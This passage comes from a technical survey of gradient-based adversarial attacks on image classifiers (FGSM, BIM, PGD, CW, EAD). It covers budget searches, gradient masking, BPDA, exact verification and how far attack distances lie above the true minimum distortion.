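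How much real networks appear to curve in the FGSM direction depends on the measurement. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted how many regions a straight line crosses. Lines in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more than lines in random directions, which the paper presents as evidence against the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner followed the target's logit along the straight line from an image to an adversarial example. On 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they found that the logit rose mostly linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The two results are compatible because many short pieces with similar slopes can form a nearly straight line. But Carlini and Wagner measured lines that end at an adversarial example,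 so their result is weak evidence that the FGSM direction leads to one.

### BIM: many smaller steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which repeats FGSM with a small step size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after every step:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left[x_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\right].$$

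Here clipping keeps each pixel value within $\epsilon$ of its original value and within the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues worked on the 0 to 255 pixel scale with $\alpha = 1$. They used the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$ steps, so 10 steps for $\epsilon = 8$ and 20 for $\epsilon = 16$. This lets a pixel reach the edge of its allowed range without making the experiments too slow. Each step requires one gradient computation. They also ran a targeted version that aims for the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another.

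On the curved example, BIM succeeds where FGSM failed. With a budget of 0.25 and five steps of 0.05, it does the following:

| Step | First input changed by | Second input changed by | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.10 |

After the second step, the slope for the first input has reversed, so BIM moves that input back while still lowering the second. FGSM at the same budget ends with a margin of 0.50. BIM's result still depends on its settings. With five equal steps, the smallest budget that works is about 0.226, slightly above the true minimum of 0.222, because the first input can only move in jumps of $\alpha$ and never stops at its best value of −0.075.

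Su and colleagues also use equal steps, with $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ for $T$ iterations. No pixel can then move further than $\epsilon$ in total, so clipping to the budget has no effect. But a pixel that reverses direction even once can't reach the edge of its range.

Iterative attacks have the largest advantage over single-step attacks on networks trained to resist single steps. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on images from a one-step attack aimed at the least likely label. At a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the network kept 74.5% accuracy against that attack, but a network trained this way kept only 3.0% against the iterative version. The one-step attack would have given no upper bound for most images, although nearly all of them had an adversarial example within the budget.

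### Projected gradient descent

BIM is closely related to projected gradient descent (PGD), a general method for optimising within a restricted region. After each gradient step, PGD projects the result, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed point. When the region is an L-infinity box around an image, clipping each pixel value separately gives the nearest allowed point, so BIM's clipping is a projection. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes repeated FGSM as essentially PGD on the negative loss. Kurakin and colleagues' update rule for BIM already includes the projection after each step, although *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) calls it the main difference between PGD and BIM.

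The practical difference is that BIM starts at the original image, while Mądry and colleagues start PGD at a random point in the box and can repeat it from many others. A random start helps when the gradient at the original image is uninformative or leads to a point where the attack stops making progress. PGD remains the usual choice for testing defences, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack.

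Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had similar losses. The researchers conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does, but acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could exist. Their evidence concerns the highest loss within one fixed budget. Estimating distance requires a further search for the smallest budget at which the label changes.

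### Turning a fixed budget into a distance

At a single budget, FGSM or BIM either succeeds or fails. To get an attack distance, one runs the attack at many budgets and keeps the smallest successful change. This takes little compute for FGSM, because the gradient at the original image doesn't depend on $\epsilon$. One gradient gives the direction for every budget, and each further budget needs only one run of the network to check the label. When BIM's step size depends on $\epsilon$, it takes a different path at each budget, so it needs a complete new run each time.

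The simplest search tries every value on a grid. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, tried 1,000 budgets from 0.001 to 1 for each image. With 10 BIM steps per budget, that takes 10,000 gradients. Bisection is much faster. It repeatedly tests the midpoint between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that succeeded. Ten halvings narrow a range from 0 to 1 to less than 0.001, using about 100 gradients. Su and colleagues use binary search for BIM, and *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, also searches for the smallest successful budget when it tests fixed-budget attacks. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* describes halving $\epsilon$ after a success and doubling it after a failure. Taken literally, that rule would end up alternating between the same two values, so a working search has to store both ends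 of the range.

Bisection assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one, which may not hold for an attack that always uses the whole budget. Changing the curved term in the example from $20\delta_1^2$ to $11\delta_1^2$ makes the margin along FGSM's line $1 - 7\epsilon + 11\epsilon^2$, so FGSM succeeds only at budgets between about 0.217 and 0.420. A bisection from 0 to 1 tests 0.5, then 0.75, and continues upwards, failing each time, so it finds no adversarial example. A grid search with steps of 0.001 finds one at about 0.217.

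This happens on real networks too. Kurakin and colleagues ran their one-step attack on a normally trained ImageNet network, using all 50,000 validation images. Accuracy under attack was 30.8% at a budget of 2 and 27.2% at budgets of 4 and 8, but it rose to 29.5% at 16. So at least 2.3% of the images were misclassified at 8 and classified correctly at 16, which is too large a difference to be due to chance with that many images.

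Training on FGSM images can make the effect much stronger. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) studied networks that suddenly lose their robustness during such training. Before the collapse, a large step in the FGSM direction could succeed where a small one failed, but afterwards the small step was more effective. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the same pattern, in which a network resists the largest allowed change but not smaller ones. A single FGSM test at the training budget would make such a network look robust, while a search that starts from small budgets could expose the weakness.

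FGSM can also fail because it uses the true label. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images, and it then classified 88.7% of FGSM images correctly at a budget of 8, but only 76.6% of unaltered ones. They call this "label leaking". A single step computed from the true label leaves a simple pattern in the image, and the network can learn to infer the label from that pattern. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack or a one-step attack that didn't use the true label.

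A safer search tries a coarse grid of budgets and then bisects just below the smallest successful one. This can still miss a narrow range of successful budgets between two grid points. *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack* (2026), which builds binary search into an attack, likewise claims only to end near a local optimum when the function is neither convex nor concave. The smallest successful budget that any search finds is still a valid upper bound, and missing a smaller one only makes the bound looser.

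### CW: minimising the distance directly

Carlini and Wagner start from the definition of minimum distortion: find the smallest change that produces the target label. Gradient descent can't handle the label condition directly, because a label stays constant as the pixels change and then jumps. They replace the condition with a loss $\ell$ that falls as the target gains on the other classes, and minimise

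$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda \, \ell(x+\delta), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{j \neq t} f_j(x') - f_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right).$$

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is positive while another class has a higher logit than the target and negative once the target's logit is the highest. The weight $\lambda$, which Carlini and Wagner call $c$, sets how much reducing this difference matters relative to keeping the change small.

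The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far the target label's score must exceed every other label's score before the loss stops decreasing. At $\kappa = 0$, the loss becomes flat as soon as the target label has the highest score. Only the distance term then has a gradient, and minimizing it moves the image back towards the original. The search therefore tends to settle near the boundary between the two labels, which makes the result useful for estimating the distance to that boundary.

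In the linear example, the loss at $\kappa = 0$ is the margin $1 + 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$ as long as that is positive. For any $\lambda$ below 0.08, the minimum of the objective is at $\delta = -\frac{\lambda}{2}(3, 4)$, which is too short to change the label. For $\lambda$ of 0.08 or more, the minimum is at (−0.12, −0.16), where the margin is zero and the L2 distance is 1/5.

A positive $\kappa$ moves the solution past the boundary. With $\lambda$ large enough, the distance in the example becomes $(1+\kappa)/5$, so $\kappa = 1$ doubles it. Carlini and Wagner use large values to make adversarial examples that also fool a second network. The share of examples that transferred between two MNIST networks rose with $\kappa$ and levelled off near 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. For estimating robustness, a large $\kappa$ only adds distance, by an amount that depends on the scale of the network's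 logits.

#### The search over the weight

In the linear example, any sufficiently large $\lambda$ would work if the solver always found the exact minimum. But gradient descent takes finite steps, and a large $\lambda$ makes the first ones too long. With a step size of 0.01 and $\lambda = 8$, the first step of plain gradient descent lands at (−0.24, −0.32), twice as far as necessary. The distance term can pull it back on a linear classifier, but if a network's boundary is curved, the step may land near a more distant part of the boundary and the search may never find the closer part.

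Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest weight $\lambda$ at which the attack succeeds. The search raises $\lambda$ after a failure and lowers it after a success. In their MNIST tests, the attack rarely succeeded with $\lambda$ below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful $\lambda$ gave a distance within 5% of the best distance found with any $\lambda$ they tried, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. These figures don't measure the gap to the true minimum, because they compare only distances that this attack found.

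This search makes CW computationally intensive. To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 search steps of 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 gradients for one image and one target. They used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, and it usually came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 iterations. Chen and colleagues use 9 search steps of 1,000 iterations each, or 9,000 gradients. Carlini and Wagner also suggest starting from several random points near the image, because a single descent can get stuck in a local minimum.

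To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack optimises a new variable $u$ and sets $x' = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(u) + 1)$. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every $u$ gives a valid image. Clipping the pixel values after each step instead can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.

Carlini and Wagner also built an L-infinity version of their attack, although Su and colleagues use the L2 one. Minimising the L-infinity norm directly works badly because only the largest pixel change affects it, so gradient descent shrinks that change while another grows. The L-infinity version instead penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fit below it.

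#### Why the loss uses logits

A loss based on the target's probability would also fall as the attack progressed, but its slope is very uneven. Suppose there are two classes and the target's logit is 14 below the other. The target's probability is then about 0.0000008, and its slope with respect to the logit gap is about the same. At the boundary the slope is 0.25, roughly 300,000 times larger. A weight large enough to start the search is far too large near the boundary, where the attack needs to balance the loss against the distance. A loss based on the logit gap has no such flat region. Carlini and Wagner found that the attack needed an average weight of about one million when the loss was 0.5 minus the target's probability.

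Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on MNIST with random targets. With the tanh variable, attacks using the logit-gap loss always succeeded, with an average L2 distance of 3.47. Attacks using the corresponding gap in probabilities succeeded 44% of the time, and their average distance of 3.22 includes only the successes.

Probabilities can also hide a network's weakness completely. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to resist attacks, made the logits of an MNIST network roughly 80 times larger on average. The probabilities of the wrong classes became so small that the computer often rounded them and the gradients to zero. Earlier attacks then failed even though adversarial examples still existed, a problem called gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the logits succeeded on every image, at an average L2 distance of 2.2, compared with 1.76 for the ordinary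 network.

### EAD: adding an L1 penalty

Chen and colleagues extended the CW objective to find changes with a small L1 size. Their attack, EAD (elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks), minimises

$$\lambda \, \ell(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \beta \|\delta\|_1$$

over valid images, with the same loss $\ell$. "Elastic net" is the statistical name for a penalty that combines L1 and squared L2 terms. The parameter $\beta$ sets the weight on the L1 term, and at $\beta = 0$ the objective is the same as CW's.

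In the linear example, the best change for each $\beta$, with $\lambda$ large enough to reach the boundary, is:

| $\beta$ | Change | L1 size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.28 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | (−0.08, −0.19) | 0.27 | 0.206 |
| 1.5 or more | (0, −0.25) | 0.25 | 0.250 |

As $\beta$ grows, the change concentrates on the input with the steeper slope until its L1 size falls to the exact minimum of 1/4, while its L2 size rises. Chen and colleagues saw the same trade-off on MNIST, where raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 lowered the average L1 distance from 22.6 to 13.6 and raised the average L2 distance from 1.95 to 2.40.

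#### The shrinkage step

The L1 term has a sharp corner at zero change, which ordinary gradient descent handles badly. EAD instead alternates two operations. It takes a gradient step on the loss and the squared L2 term, which gives a temporary image $z$. It then shrinks each pixel's change towards zero:

$$S_\beta(z)_i = \begin{cases} \min(z_i - \beta,\, 1) & \text{if } z_i - x_i > \beta \\ x_i & \text{if } |z_i - x_i| \le \beta \\ \max(z_i + \beta,\, 0) & \text{if } z_i - x_i < -\beta. \end{cases}$$

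Suppose a pixel starts at 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.001. If the gradient step moves it to 0.5004, shrinkage resets it to exactly 0.5. If the step moves it to 0.52, shrinkage brings it to 0.519. Pixels that contribute little return to their original values, so the attack changes fewer pixels. EAD also adds momentum to speed up the search. With 9 search steps over $\lambda$ and 1,000 iterations each, it computes 9,000 gradients, the same as CW at those settings.

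In the standard form of this algorithm, the shrinkage threshold is the step size times the weight on the L1 term. Chen and colleagues use $\beta$ alone as the threshold, so at their starting step size of 0.01, the shrinkage corresponds to an L1 weight 100 times the $\beta$ in their objective.

This affects one of their comparisons. When they added the L1 term to CW's tanh method, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 only reduced the average L1 distance on MNIST from 22.5 to 22.3. They attribute this to the tanh method's difficulty with L1 terms. But at those distances the L1 term is only about 0.2, compared with a squared L2 distance of about 4, so it would have had little effect even with a perfect solver. EAD was in effect applying a much stronger penalty. Its adversarial examples are still valid, because their validity doesn't depend on the objective that produced them.

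Too strong a penalty can also increase the L1 distance. When Chen and colleagues selected adversarial examples for the smallest L1 distance on CIFAR-10, the average was 5.2 at $\beta = 0.005$ but 6.6 at $\beta = 0.05$. They attribute the increase to excessive shrinking.

#### Choosing the final example

An EAD run produces many images that the network classifies as the target label, and a decision rule determines which one is returned. The elastic-net rule selects the image with the smallest $\beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$, and the L1 rule selects the one with the smallest L1 distance. On MNIST with $\beta = 0.001$, switching from the elastic-net rule to the L1 rule reduced the average L1 distance from 17.4 to 14.1 but raised the average L2 distance from 2.00 to 2.21. Studies that report EAD distances therefore need to state both the rule and $\beta$.

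At $\beta = 0$, EAD has the same objective as CW, but the two attacks use different solvers. They gave slightly different average L2 distances on MNIST in this case, 1.97 for CW and 1.95 for EAD.

Chen and colleagues also report that EAD's L1 distances on ImageNet are 87% smaller than those of an L1 version of BIM. This comparison somewhat favors EAD, because the BIM version moves along the gradient itself, which is the best direction for L2 rather than L1.

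### Checking and combining the bounds

Every successful change has a size in every norm, so each attack gives an upper bound in all three. Chen and colleagues measured all three sizes for attacks with random targets on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network. All three attacks below succeeded on every attempt, so leaving out failures doesn't distort the averages:

| Attack | Average L1 | Average L2 | Average L-infinity |
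|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 864.2 | 2.079 | 0.010 |
| CW | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 |

Each attack gives the smallest distance in the norm it was designed for. BIM's average L2 distance is almost three times CW's, and its average L1 distance is 21 times EAD's. These larger distances are valid upper bounds but poor estimates. When several attacks succeed on the same image, the smallest of their distances in a given norm is also a valid upper bound. Scionis and colleagues use this minimum for each image as the reference for judging individual attacks.

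A bound should be checked on an image that a file can store. CW treats pixel values as continuous, and rounding them to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file can undo a very small change. Carlini and Wagner round the values and, if the attack no longer succeeds, adjust one pixel at a time until it does. They report that this adjustment never failed.

If a change to the input alters the label, its size is a valid upper bound, even if the attack used a badly chosen step size or a miscalculated gradient. The attacks therefore differ only in how often they find a bound and how tight it is. Later, stronger attacks have often found smaller changes.

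| Attack | Norm it serves | What it returns | Typical cost in gradients | Main weakness as an estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity | One altered image per budget; with a search, the smallest successful step along one line | 1 | Tries a single direction, so it often fails or finds a change that is much too large |
| BIM | L-infinity | One altered image per budget; with a search, the smallest successful budget found | 10 per budget, or about 100 with bisection | Depends on the step size, and bisection can miss smaller successful budgets |
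| CW | L2 | The successful change with the smallest L2 size found | 9,000 | Slow, and can get stuck in a local minimum |
| EAD | L1, combined with L2 | The successful change with the smallest L1 or elastic-net size found | 9,000 | Depends on $\beta$ and the decision rule, and can also get stuck in a local minimum |

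## How far attack distances lie above the true minimum

An attack distance is too large whenever the search misses the nearest adversarial example. On small networks, exact solvers can find the nearest one, so researchers have measured the excess directly. For good attacks, the excess averages roughly 2% to 13%, though on some images the attack distance is more than one and a half times the minimum. On large networks, researchers can usually only compare attacks with each other.

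### Why a search stops short

Gradient descent lowers the margin from wherever it starts, so it can miss the nearest adversarial example when the margin rises before it falls along the way there. Suppose the input is a single number $t$, with a margin of 1 at $t = 0$. To the right, the margin falls steadily and reaches zero at $t = 0.5$. To the left, it rises to 1.2 at $t = -0.1$, then drops steeply and reaches zero at $t = -0.2$. An attack that follows the gradient from 0 goes right and returns a distance of 0.5, although the minimum is 0.2. Running it for longer or with smaller steps returns the same distance.

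In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) examined why the CW attack's worst results on a small MNIST network lay above the true minimum distance. For most targets, gradient descent at first led away from the nearest adversarial example. When they moved the image slightly towards that example before starting, the attack converged to it. Random first steps didn't help much, probably because few random directions in a 784-pixel space point towards the example.

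Poor settings can also keep an attack from finding the minimum distance. With too few steps, the attack stops while the distance is still falling. With a fixed step size, it can keep jumping across the boundary instead of settling on it, and none of the attacks that ranked first in *AttackBench* used one. The wrong loss can leave the attack with almost no gradient to follow, as when CW used probabilities instead of logits. A careful tester can fix all of these, but gradient masking is harder to deal with because it is a property of the network.

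### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients when they are useless for finding adversarial examples that nevertheless exist. Attack distances on such a network come out too large, or the attack fails completely, even if the minimum distortion is no larger than for an ordinary network. (Masking can mislead CLEVER too, because CLEVER samples gradients.)

Some networks learn to mask their gradients during training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows necessarily from the design of a defence. They describe three forms:

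- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defence randomly alters the input or the network. The gradient from a single run is then a poor guide to the average behaviour.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. They often arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly on its own output, which amounts to one extremely deep network.

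To see how common the problem was, they examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued for robustness against an attacker with full access, but without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to the budgets that the original papers had set. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. (For three of them, the original papers also proposed adding adversarial training, and these figures are for the defence alone.)

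The other two defences trained the network on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues' version, which uses PGD, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, and the new attacks did not invalidate its paper's claims.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which has no access to the network's gradients, succeeds more often than a white-box one.
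- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples within a budget where the gradient attack found none.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

An attacker with more information or more freedom should never do worse, so each of these signs means that something is wrong with the attack. They don't always mean that the network masks its gradients. Kurakin and colleagues' one-step attack did worse at a budget of 16 than at 8 on a normally trained ImageNet network, more likely because a single step is crude.

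A defence can also mask its gradients without showing any of the signs on Athalye and colleagues' list. They warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, focusing on defences that inject random noise into the network.

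### Replacing an unusable gradient

Athalye and colleagues worked around shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Backpropagation runs the network forward to get its output, then works backward through the layers, combining their derivatives. BPDA keeps the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass it replaces the layer that has no useful derivative with a smooth function that behaves similarly.

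The simplest case is a defence that applies some clean-up step $h$ to the image and passes the result to an ordinary classifier with margin $g$. The cleaned image is close to the original, so $h(x) \approx x$, and BPDA takes the derivative as if $h$ returned its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_x\, g(h(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x\, g(x)\Big|_{x=h(\hat x)}.$$

In practice, the attacker cleans the current image, computes the ordinary classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to update the uncleaned image.

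In the linear example with margin $1 + 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$, a defence might round both inputs to the nearest 0.1. If the starting values are multiples of 0.1, a tiny change to either input has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and FGSM doesn't change the inputs. BPDA ignores the rounding on the backward pass and recovers the gradient (3, 4). Lowering both inputs by slightly more than 0.15 makes each round down by 0.2, and the margin becomes 1 − 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.4. No smaller L-infinity change works, because it would lower each rounded input by at most 0.1 and leave a margin of at least 0.3. The defence therefore raises the minimum distortion by 5%, from 1/7 (about 0.143) to 0.15, but an ordinary gradient attack would find no adversarial example at any distance.

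The attacker should use the stand-in only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using it on both passes made the attack many times less effective or completely ineffective. Keeping the real forward pass also means that every reported success is against the real network. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding jumps between levels, so its derivative is useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out a warning sign in the original evaluation, where adversarial examples made on a different network fooled the defended one more often than the white-box attack did. BPDA with a continuous version of the encoding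 reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0%. A network that combined the encoding with adversarial training was still significantly weaker than Mądry and colleagues' network, which had no encoding, probably because the combined version had trained against a weak attack.

The other two forms of obfuscation need different remedies. If the defence is randomised, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If the defence runs a long optimisation loop on the input, the attacker searches over new variables that produce only images the loop leaves unchanged, so there is no need to differentiate through the loop.

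### Exact minimum distortion by verification

Measuring how far an attack distance lies above the minimum requires knowing the minimum, which a complete verifier can find for a small network. Given an image and a distance, the verifier either proves that no adversarial example lies within that distance or returns one. Repeating this check with bisection narrows the range that contains the minimum. Carlini and colleagues did this with Reluplex, starting from the distance found by CW and stopping when the range was smaller than 0.001.

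The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, which either pass their input through or output zero. If every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and the problem is easy, but $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. A verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, hand this job to general-purpose optimisation software. They write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which all constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Let $s$ be the input to a ReLU unit, with known limits $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, and let $r$ be its output. A variable $a$, which must be 0 or 1, records the unit's state:

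$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge s, \qquad r \le u\,a, \qquad r \le s - l(1-a).$$

If $a = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $r = s$. If $a = 0$, the first and third force $r = 0$. The solver looks for the smallest change to the image that satisfies these constraints for every unit and gives a different label. It branches on the values of $a$ and drops any branch that can't improve on the best solution so far.

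Many units don't need such a variable, because simple bounds often prove that a unit's input stays positive or stays negative when the image can change only slightly. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLU units, had only about 1,900 undecided units per image on average, and the solver hit its 20-minute limit on 0.31% of images. But that network had been trained to make such proofs easier, and it misclassified 73% of unaltered images. On an MNIST network with only 500 units and a different kind of training, about 300 units stayed undecided and the solver timed out on 16% of images. The number of units alone is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify.

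These figures are for checking a fixed budget. Finding the minimum distance can be much harder, because the search is not restricted to a small region. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) could find the minimum L1 distance only for its smaller MNIST networks.

Newer verifiers are faster, but size is still the main obstacle. *FocusBranch* (2026) handles attacks that change only a few pixels, by any amount. With a limit of 30 minutes per case for most networks, it settled 99.8% of cases with three changed pixels and 86.6% with five. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the same choice researchers faced in 2017, between approximating, as the incomplete verifiers that give certified radii do, and using more computation to get an exact answer.

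### The measured excess

Carlini and colleagues compared CW's distances with exact minimum distances on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units and 97% accuracy, and on an adversarially trained version of it. They used versions of CW for the L-infinity and L1 norms. For each network and norm, they ran 90 searches, targeting all nine wrong labels for each of ten images.

| Network | Norm | Searches finished | Average CW distance | Average minimum | Average reduction |
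|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The distances cover only the finished searches, and six searches are too few to support a conclusion about L1 on the ordinary network. A minimum 11.6% below the attack distance puts the attack distance about 13% above the minimum. Many errors were much larger than this average. In those cases the minimum was 30% or 40% lower, so the attack distance was 43% or 67% too large. When CW did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly on that image for many other labels.

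More than half the searches for the true minimum on the ordinary network timed out, so nobody knows how far the attack distances exceed the minimum in those cases. The searches that finished were not typical, with an average CW distance in L-infinity of 0.042, compared with 0.063 for all 90.

Overestimating the minimum distance matters less for comparing two networks if the overestimate is similar for both. On the 35 L-infinity searches that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average CW distance by a factor of 4.3 and the average true minimum by a factor of 4.2. The improvement measured with CW was therefore nearly correct, even though the distances themselves were too large. This gives some support to ranking networks by attack distance, but it comes from one pair of tiny networks, and gradient masking in either would have distorted the comparison.

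Tjeng and colleagues measured something different, namely how many vulnerable images PGD misses at a fixed budget. They settled every image in the MNIST test set for four networks of the same design, with 4,804 ReLU units each. Each network had trained to resist the budget in its row:

| L-infinity budget | Error without attack | Error under PGD | True error under attack | Share of vulnerable images PGD found |
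|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

The last column is calculated from the other three and includes only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack. At a budget of 0.4, PGD missed more than 40% of the vulnerable images.

These misses don't show how far PGD's distances exceed the minimum. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, and its success rate dropped sharply as the minimum approached the budget. For an image with a minimum of 0.39, PGD could fail at a budget of 0.40 and succeed at 0.42, only 8% above the minimum. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this drop to make a network look robust by training it so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the test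 budget.

Using several attacks seems to reduce the excess. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compared exact distances with the results of a pool of seven attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The average excess was between 2.04% and 4.65%. On those networks, a simple formula fitted to the attack distances would closely predict the exact ones, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. The excess was smaller than in Carlini and colleagues' test, perhaps because of the pool, but the networks also differed.

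*Robustness distributions in neural network verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) examined how exact distances vary across images. It used complete verifiers to find, for each image, the largest L-infinity distance within which the label provably stays correct. For 11 of 12 MNIST networks, the results were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of large values. A few very robust images can therefore pull up the average distance, so the median better describes a typical image. The paper also found that complete verification took too much computation to give dependable distributions for its convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, which are much smaller than typical ImageNet networks. The group's software package, VERONA, can build the same distributions from attacks or from verifiers, according to PyPI's *Neural Network Robustness Analysis Framework*, so a tester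 can run both on the same images.

### Taking the smallest distance over several attacks

When exact verification is too slow, the practical remedy is to run several different attacks and keep the best result for each image. Two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different images, so together they can succeed on more images than either does alone.

AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), applies this idea at a fixed budget by combining four attacks. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. One of these uses the ordinary training loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits, which doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by the same positive factor. The third attack, FAB, looks for the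 smallest successful change. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients, which gives some protection against gradient masking. The user has no parameters to tune, so a badly chosen step size can't make a defence look strong.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack, with evaluations of more than 120 models. They don't treat its result as final, so they invite attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack flags that it may be overestimating robustness. The full set of attacks may be more than many models need, since *Less is more* found that shorter sequences often give comparable results with much less computation. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) likewise treats attacks that need less computation as a way to get reasonably tight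 upper bounds on robust accuracy.

AttackBench measures the attacks themselves. It ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, it takes the smallest distance that any attack found as the best known. It then scores each attack by how close its curve of robust accuracy against budget comes to the curve for these best-known distances:

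$$\text{optimality} = \frac{A\,\epsilon_0 - U}{A\,\epsilon_0 - U^*}.$$

Here $A$ is the model's ordinary accuracy, $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which no image remains correctly classified under the best-known distances, and $U$ and $U^*$ are the areas under the attack's curve and the best-known curve up to $\epsilon_0$. An attack that always matches the best-known distance scores 100%.

The optimality score does not measure how far an attack's distances exceed the best-known ones. Suppose the best-known distances for two images are 0.2 and 0.4, and an attack finds 0.3 and 0.5. Its optimality is then 50%. If we add a third image with a best-known distance of 4.0, and the attack matches it, optimality rises to 97% because $\epsilon_0$ is now ten times larger. The attack's distances on the first two images, on which the model is easier to fool, are still 50% and 25% above the best-known values.

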